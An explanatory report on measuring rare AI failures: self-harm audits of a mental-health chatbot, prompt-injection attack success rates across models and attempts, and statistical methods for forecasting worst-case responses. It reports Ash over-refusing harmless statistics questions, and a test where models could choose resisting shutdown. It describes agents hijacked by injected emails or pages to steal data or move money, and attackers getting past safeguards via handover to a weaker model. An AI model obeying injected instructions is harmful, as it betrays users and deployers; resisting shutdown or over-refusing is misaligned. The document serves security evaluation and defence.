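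Deployers can also give an agent a confirmation policy, which sets out when it should ask the user before acting. In the adversarial workplace tests in OpenAI's Astra system card, such a policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but lowered Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The choice of model mattered even more, since Astra made fewer errors without the policy than Sol did with it. In Anthropic's self-harm conversations, by contrast, the system prompt mattered more than the model.

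Anthropic's single-reply scores also combine results from seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). If each language had an equal share of the suicide and self-harm test and all the failures were in one of them, the overall API failure rate of 0.7% would mean a rate of 4.9% in that language. A company whose users write in another language, such as Spanish or Swahili, has no score for them.

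The users may matter most, as the travel and counselling example suggests. OpenAI's forecasts leave out business accounts and API traffic, so a deployer has to examine its own conversations.

### A mental-health app that audited itself

Ash is a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash's results on published safety tests with its performance in 20,000 real conversations. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, so the company was largely assessing its own product, although an ethics board at New York University approved the study.

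Slingshot AI trained its chatbot, Ash, to recognise a risk of suicide or self-harm and offer crisis resources such as the 988 line. When a separate classifier detects a risk in the user's messages, the app also displays a banner with crisis resources.

For the published tests, the researchers used Ash without the classifier. They ran ten prompts about self-harm and suicide 100 times each, and 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful. After the follow-up message "This is for a presentation", 10% were harmful. GPT-5.2's figures were 29% and 23%, but the researchers ran it through the API with no system prompt. Fable 5.1's two sets of scores suggest that the gap might have been smaller if they had tested the ChatGPT app instead.

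The study's highest test result for suicide and self-harm, 11.27%, is how often Ash directly answered 30 questions about suicide, not how often it caused harm. Some of those questions are only about public statistics, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, and answering them directly is harmless. Ash did so about 5% of the time, which looks like excessive caution.

For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and flagged 800. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. Ash provided no crisis resources in the remaining three,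 which mentioned self-harm but not suicide.

Those three failures give very different rates depending on the denominator. The study reports the first two rates below, and the other two can be calculated from its counts.

| Denominator | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.003% to 0.044% |
| Conversations the language model flagged | 3 of 800 | 0.38% | 0.08% to 1.1% |
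| Flagged conversations, minus 264 in which psychologists found no risk | 3 of 536 | 0.56% | 0.12% to 1.6% |
| Real risks that the classifier missed | 3 of 80 | 3.8% | 0.8% to 10.6% |

Slingshot AI can use the first rate for planning and should expect about 15 failures of this kind in 100,000 conversations. The third rate, which is 37 times higher, is more relevant to a user who mentions self-harm. The last rate estimates how often the chatbot fails when the classifier has already failed.

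The intervals are wide because three is a small count. The researchers would see three or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 0.6, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.8. Dividing 0.6 and 8.8 by the number of conversations gives approximately the ends of each interval. The upper end is about 14 times the lower, and the true uncertainty is greater if several conversations came from the same user.

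Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash failed far more often in the tests than in real use. Its lowest failure rate in the tests was 0.4%, compared with 0.015% across all the real conversations. But every prompt in the 0.4% test concerned suicide or self-harm, while the language model flagged only 4% of the real conversations for either. Among those flagged conversations, Ash failed 0.38% of the time, almost the same rate as in the test.

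The two figures also measure different things, because the test counted harmful content from the chatbot alone, while the audit counted cases where the whole product failed to provide crisis resources. A reply that gave dangerous advice along with the 988 number would pass the audit.

The three failures were fairly mild. In one, the only sign of risk was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number, and the user later left a grateful comment.

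The audit may have missed other failures, and the researchers call their estimate a lower bound. Psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. If Ash had failed to respond to a risk in one in 2,000 of those, there would be about ten more failures. The search was also less thorough in December, when a conversation needed three positive results out of four to be flagged, compared with one in September. This may partly explain why all three failures came from September. Stamatis and colleagues add that results could differ for other groups, such as people who have recently left psychiatric hospital.

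### How many conversations a deployer needs

Suppose a deployer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its product fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about self-harm. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 such conversations without a failure. If 4% of its conversations are relevant, as in the Ash audit, it has to collect 75,000 to find those 3,000. At 200 conversations a day, that takes just over a year.

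Each failure raises the number of relevant conversations the deployer needs, to about 4,700 with one failure and about 7,800 with three. Ash had three failures in 800 flagged conversations, so its audit cannot support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 conversations for that group.

A deployer that meets the target can still fail to prove it. If its true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, it would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 conversations. To have a 90% chance of seeing none, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000.

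The product may also change before the year is over. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 in June 2026 and the one for Fable 5.1 in September, then announced Fable 5.2 in November. Unless the deployer stays with an old version, most of its 3,000 conversations will come from models it no longer uses. A new system prompt or document library causes the same problem.

Replaying saved conversations, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT traffic, would avoid some of the delay. With users' permission, the deployer could save 3,000 relevant openings and have each new configuration answer them before release. Like OpenAI's simulation, this would miss failures that develop over a conversation. Someone would also still have to judge the replies, which would take a clinician 250 hours at five minutes each.

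## Prompt injection: success rates for an attacker who tries repeatedly

A deployer would learn little about prompt injection by replaying saved conversations, because few of them contain an attack. Suppose one agent session in a million includes a malicious email or web page, and half of these attacks succeed. The harm rate is only 0.5 per million sessions, but someone who attacks a particular company's agent has a 50% chance of success on the first try.

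Unlike ordinary users, who come across a model's weaknesses by accident, an attacker can look for them, choose the task where the agent is weakest, and try something different after each failure. Security tests therefore often report the attack success rate at *k* attempts, the probability that at least one of them succeeds. OpenAI uses the same idea when it tests jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

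### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that in an internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. But on Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scores differ partly because the internal test averages over single queries, while the Gray Swan test allows the attacker 15 attempts. But the usual conversion formula turns a 0.21% failure rate into a 3.1% chance of success within 15 attempts, well below the Gray Swan score of 8.5%. If the earlier internal score of 96.23% belongs to Sol, the formula gives 44%, well above Sol's Gray Swan score of 27.0%, so no single correction would reconcile the two tests.

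The two tests also use different attacks. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training, so Astra was probably trained against similar attacks. Gray Swan took its attacks from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models, and kept the ones that worked on many of those models. It also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have made the attacks less successful.

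If the 96.23% is Sol's, failures fell 18-fold between the two models on the internal test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. The threefold drop is probably the better guide for a deployer, because the deployer's attackers will not be using OpenAI's training tools.

### The same benchmark for Claude models

Anthropic also reports results on the benchmark that Gray Swan built with several AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Each scenario gives an agent a realistic task and the attacker a harmful goal, such as stealing private data or moving money. The tasks involve writing code, calling software tools or operating a computer through its screen.

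| Model and source | Attacks in the set | Success at 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's July card | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July card | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's September card | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September card | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's September card | 1,810 | not given | 27.0% |
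| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September card | 1,810 | not given | 8.5% |

The rate at which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks to the benchmark, and Sol also did worse on the larger set. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave on its safety classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model. This made no difference to the Fable models' robustness on the benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

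The September sets are almost the same size, which allows a rough comparison between the companies. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection and ran Astra with safeguards enabled, so the comparison should, if anything, favour Astra.

Fable 5.1's score comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the 15-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.4%. The range could be wider still, because Gray Swan ran many of the same attacks more than once. The score is also an average across different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

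### Why 200 attempts did not guarantee success

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows what goes wrong when someone applies the conversion formula to an average. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer without added safeguards. If every attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in 40 attempts would be

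1 − 0.822^40 = 99.96%.

Yet after 200 attempts, the success rate was only 78.6%, probably because the scenarios differed greatly in difficulty. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, so the attacker probably succeeded in eleven scenarios and failed all 200 times in each of the other three. By the rule of three, if 200 independent attempts at a scenario all fail, that attacker's success rate there is at most about 1.5% per attempt, with 95% confidence. In some of the other eleven, the rate must have been well above 17.8%.

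The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and test | Success at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Success if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
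| GPT-5.6 Sol, July set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is nearly right for Opus 4.5 at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, because attackers break the easy scenarios early and further attempts on those don't raise the share broken. If attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula gives an upper limit for the average success rate across scenarios, as it does for users whose risk is uneven, but not for the rate in the weakest scenario.

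An attacker who can choose the scenario will prefer the one where attacks succeed most often. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, an average of 0.18%, but all five were in the same scenario, where the rate was 2.5%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is about 32%, compared with 2.7% at the average rate. A company whose agent does that kind of task every day should use that scenario's rate instead of the average.

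Rates also vary with the surface, the kind of environment in which the agent works. In a coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so its 17.8% rate would have been badly misleading for a company that used it only for that kind of coding. In Anthropic's July card, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding and 29.7% in a web browser. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

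A single setting can affect the measured success rate. The July card listed a 0.39% attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use, supposedly with thinking (the model's reasoning before it answers) turned off. Gray Swan later discovered that thinking had been on in those runs. The September figure, with thinking actually off, was 3.57%, although an older model handled some requests, which may account for part of the rise.

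### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed benchmark uses the same attacks on every model, which makes models easier to compare. But a model can resist all the known attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one, so a good score may create false confidence. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from experience. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios with earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer Claude models.

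In July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. The model would probably seem safer to a reader who saw only the first number than to one who saw only the second.

By September, Gray Swan had a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%, breaking all 40. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

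These results may overstate the danger to a real company. Both versions of Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have such favourable conditions. It also notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the older version's results may understate the danger in one respect, because it had not practised against Opus 5 and a determined attacker could.

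The September results also show one safeguard weakening another. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over suspected cybersecurity requests, is more vulnerable to injection than Fable 5.1. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on the requests it answered succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The product's overall attack success rate was 9.26%, so a deployer that looked only at the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself would have missed nearly all the risk.

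### Tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic runs probes in many of its products, which inspect what a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The September card gives results for Fable 5.1 with and without these protections.

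| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without probes | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
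| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | no successes |

The safeguards are probes in the first three rows and auto mode in the last. Against the stronger Shade, probes cut the number of successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. They would help a great deal against an attacker who tries once but very little against one who tries 200 times.

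Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in computer use than in coding on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, but this table shows that it was far more vulnerable in coding against Shade. Most of the successful attacks in coding came through Opus 4.8, which handled only about a tenth of the requests in Shade's computer-use test. A deployer can't assume from one test that a surface is safe.

The browser results have attracted the most attention. With auto mode on, Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 scenarios, which by the rule of three is compatible with failures in up to 2.3% of similar ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, given OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved, but "solved" is too strong a word for this result. For the September test, Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and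 one of them got through auto mode in Claude Fable 5, again after a handover to Opus 4.8.

The right column for a deployer depends on its product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs probes, so the raw browser figure doesn't describe the risk to any Cowork customer. A company that builds its own agent on the API has to check which protections it gets. It also has to check its model version, because these figures are for Fable 5.1, not Fable 5.2.

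### What a deployer can infer about losses

The expected loss from one attacker is the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds multiplied by the damage one success allows. That chance depends on the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts the attacker can make, and the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and blocks the attacker.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the deployer detects each failed attempt with probability *d*. The attacker can succeed on the first try, or fail without being noticed and start again in the same position. If *S* is the chance of eventual success with unlimited attempts, then

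*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts, no detection | 200 attempts, no detection | Unlimited attempts, 10% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 1% | 14% | 87% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 1% |

Without detection, a low success rate only delays an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. Detection limits the attacker's chance of eventual success. When the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is much smaller than the chance of detection per attempt, *d*, halving *p* roughly halves the chance of eventual success.

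A persistent attacker may eventually get in, but a lower single-attempt success rate still helps because the attacker needs more attempts, and the deployer may notice one of them. At Opus 4.6's 17.8%, an attacker needs about six attempts on average. At the 0.07% that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 in computer use, the average is about 1,400. If the deployer noticed only one failed attempt in 100 and then stopped the attacker, the attacker would still succeed about 96% of the time against Opus 4.6, but only about 7% of the time against Fable 5.1. More attempts also take more money and time, so some attackers will give up or choose another target.

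The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is doubtful because successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. It also assumes that the deployer can see the failed attempts, but an attacker may practise on another copy of the same model and send the deployer only the attack that worked best. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of attacks that transferred well between models, so this is a realistic concern, although an attack may work less well against a company's own instructions and tools. Users can't be relied on to notice an attack either, because a hijacked agent may finish their task without mentioning anything unusual.

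Some attackers try each target only once but reach many targets. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. If a million agents each read one attack, and 0.07% of the attacks succeeded, the attacker would hijack about 700 agents, even though each user's risk would be small. The developer might notice the same text arriving in many places, which a single deployer could not.

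To estimate its expected financial loss from these probabilities, a deployer also has to estimate how many attackers it will face, which no model test measures. Suppose 50 attackers a year each make 15 attempts and stop after one success, and each success costs the company $20,000. At the Gray Swan rates, the expected annual loss would be $10,000 with Fable 5.1 (1.0%) and $85,000 with Astra (8.5%). Real attackers may be less skilled than the people who won places in the benchmark, or better informed about the company, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing options.

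One such option is to limit the agent's access so that no successful attack could cost the company more than $500. With Astra and this limit, the company's expected loss would be at most $2,125 a year, less than with the more robust model and no limit. Unlike the attack success rate, the $500 limit would still apply if a much stronger attacker appeared, provided the agent couldn't change it.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single success could ruin the company. If each attacker has a 1.0% chance of success, 50 independent attackers have about a 40% chance of at least one success. A company that could absorb a $20,000 loss might accept that risk, but a hospital whose agent could delete patient records should not.

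## Forecasting the worst response among millions of queries

When a single failure could be ruinous, a developer needs to know how bad a model's worst response after release will be. The queries that trigger it may be too rare to appear in any test. Even OpenAI's tests on replayed ChatGPT traffic can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, propose a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurs.

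### Near misses in a clean test

A typical test records one response to each query and marks it good or bad. But a language model generates text partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful response once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion will both nearly always pass a test that asks them once, but the first is a million times more likely to fail, and the forecast uses that difference.

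Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets one response:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

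If every query has the same elicitation probability, this is the familiar 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The two invented models below have the same harm rate, 5 bad responses per 100,000 queries. Model A has that chance of failing on each query. Model B has a 50% chance of failing on one query in 10,000 and never fails on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test of 1,000 queries shows no failure | 95% | 95% |
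| Expected failures in 10 million queries | 500 | 500 |
| Aggregate risk in 10 million queries | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Worst-query risk in 10 million queries | 0.005% | 50% |
| Behaviour frequency, with a 10% threshold | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both models would probably pass the test and then fail about 500 times after release, simply because the deployment is 10,000 times larger than the test. The models differ only in their worst-query risk and behaviour frequency.

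### The Gumbel-tail method

In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate for the riskiest query in every 1,000. The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to estimate the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in 100,000 or a million, which the test was too small to include.

It first turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

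ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The inner part, −log *p*, is 0 when failure is certain and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Taking the logarithm of that and reversing the sign gives a score that rises with *p* and can be any real number. A straight line through these scores can therefore be extended indefinitely without implying a probability above 100%.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and other maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so

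log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern partly because of an analogy with the way language models improve during training. The analogy is only suggestive, and the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence. To find *a* and *b*, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, which rearranges to

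*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Because *a* is negative, the score rises linearly with log *n*. Converting it back gives the forecast, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))), so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by 10^(1/*a*), which is less than 1.

A simple example uses a line through two points instead of ten. The one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has 1 in 10,000. Between them, −log *p* shrinks by a third, and the forecast is based on the assumption that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

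| Query | −log *p* | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

If the line holds, the riskiest 1% of queries would produce about 1.3 failures per million queries sent. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would show no failure 99.9% of the time, but 10 million queries would produce about 13 failures. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries, also grows faster than the risk from the worst single query. At 100,000 queries, aggregate risk would be at least 12%, while the riskiest query would fail only about 1.7% of the time. A persistent attacker might send that query repeatedly, which would raise the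 chance of at least one failure.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the next two forecasts would be about 0.9% and 6%, roughly four times as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects, meant to coax a chatbot into revealing information it should withhold. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the risk from the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the maximum they measured. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so extrapolates mostly from typical queries.

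| Measure | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a blog post about the paper, gives a higher success rate of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

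The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method leans towards caution. An underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes testing effort. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue for choosing an estimator according to which mistake would be worse for the intended use.

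Most of these forecasts concern the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling responses. The probability of a harmful response in any wording is higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though these probabilities were much larger and left less room for error. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

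Another experiment is more relevant to deployers because the "worst query" would be one company's system prompt, and all of that company's customers would be exposed to it. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave a model multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as resisting being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing the bad option under any of the system prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method, but the error rose to 14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

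The largest deployments Jones and colleagues studied had 500,000 queries, while popular chatbots handle billions a day. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, and they tested at most three.

### Measuring one query's risk cheaply

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many responses. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 responses will contain no failure 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed.

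The researchers make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and sample responses from the copy. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and count harmless responses as zero. The average over all responses estimates the original model's elicitation probability. For example, if half of the copy's responses are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

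Angell and colleagues also sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to five small open models. They compared each model's most predictable response with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
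| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B's 74% in the right-hand column is the share of harmful requests that drew at least one flagged response. Most of these requests fail only rarely, so someone who sends one has less than a 74% chance of getting help. Errors by the automated judge may also inflate the column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would give a request that drew only harmless responses a 63% chance of at least one flag. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's responses.

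For individual users, the most useful finding is that rewording a request often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response in 100 tries to 11% of the requests as originally worded and to 61% in their riskiest rewording. Two people who want the same thing can therefore face very different risks depending on how they phrase it.

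This kind of importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. The study also covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

### When real queries differ from the test

Both papers assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of query is equally common in both. Their experiments guaranteed this. Jones and colleagues split one batch of machine-written queries into a test set and a deployment set. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to the test and used the rest as the deployment. Each request had 25 versions, so practically every request in the deployment had another version in the test. Their accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence about how well the method would work on new kinds of request.

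In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where it did worst, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

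Test and deployment prompts were random draws from the same collection, so a difference between their distributions cannot explain these errors. But each test had only 44 prompts. In a separate analysis of a similar measure with one of the models, forecasts from 5,000 prompts were slightly too high on average.

Forecasts can be too low when the test happens to miss a rare kind of query. Suppose the worked example also included an unusual kind of query that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the total and fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line would not change and the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would still be 1.7%. But 10 million real queries would include about 100 of the unusual kind, and about 50 of those would get bad responses, in addition to the 13 failures already expected.

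Checking that test queries resemble real ones overall doesn't solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum show that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their highest scores. They prove this by moving about two queries in every *n* far up the scale, which barely affects the overall comparison but determines the maximum among *n*.

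They suggest training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the same rare kinds of attack as the final test, and a developer can't include a kind of query that nobody has thought of.

Real queries also change after release, because attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for it as it becomes more capable. Jones and colleagues left such changes for later work. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of queries can matter. The researchers estimated how often models write extremely long responses to artificially generated prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 55% with prompts generated one way and 0.9%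 with prompts generated another way. These prompts are much stranger than anything most people type, and the researchers present their figures as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

### Who sends the worst query

Even a perfect forecast of the maximum would not show who sends the query. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that one query in 10 million has an elicitation probability of at least 50%. With a billion queries a day, about 100 such queries arrive daily. The forecast is the same whether these queries are equally likely to come from anyone or all come from one user in 1,000. In the first case, a person who sends 20 messages a day has about a 0.07% chance of sending one within a year. In the second, the chance is about 52% for each user in that group, if they send as many messages as everyone else.

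This kind of concentration does occur, at least in harmless settings. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem about a juggler, 82% of a model's failures came from versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. A pupil whose worksheet had that fraction would be much more likely to get a wrong answer from the model than a classmate whose worksheet had a different fraction. Neither pupil could tell this from the model's accuracy, which was over 99.9% on some of these problems.

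In the misuse experiments, a forecast that one request in a million will produce dangerous instructions mainly describes the risk to people other than the sender. For self-harm, the sender is usually the person at risk. A line fitted to everyone's queries could miss vulnerable users altogether, so a developer who wanted a forecast for them would need test queries from those users, or realistic imitations, and would have to fit a separate line to those queries' scores.

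Jones and colleagues also propose measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment to track how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. This would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests and let the developer see which conversations were close to failure before anything went wrong. The developer would also have to generate many extra responses to real people's messages, including those from people in crisis, and decide what to do about someone whose own response had been safe.

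## Conformal prediction: what can be guaranteed on average and for one case

A forecast of rare failures is an estimate, and it can be wrong by a factor of 50. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the late 1990s, gives a guarantee instead. It widens any model's predictions until they contain the truth at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The proof needs almost no assumptions about the data. But the 90% is an average over cases, and statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% for each individual case under such weak assumptions.

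### Calibrating on held-out cases

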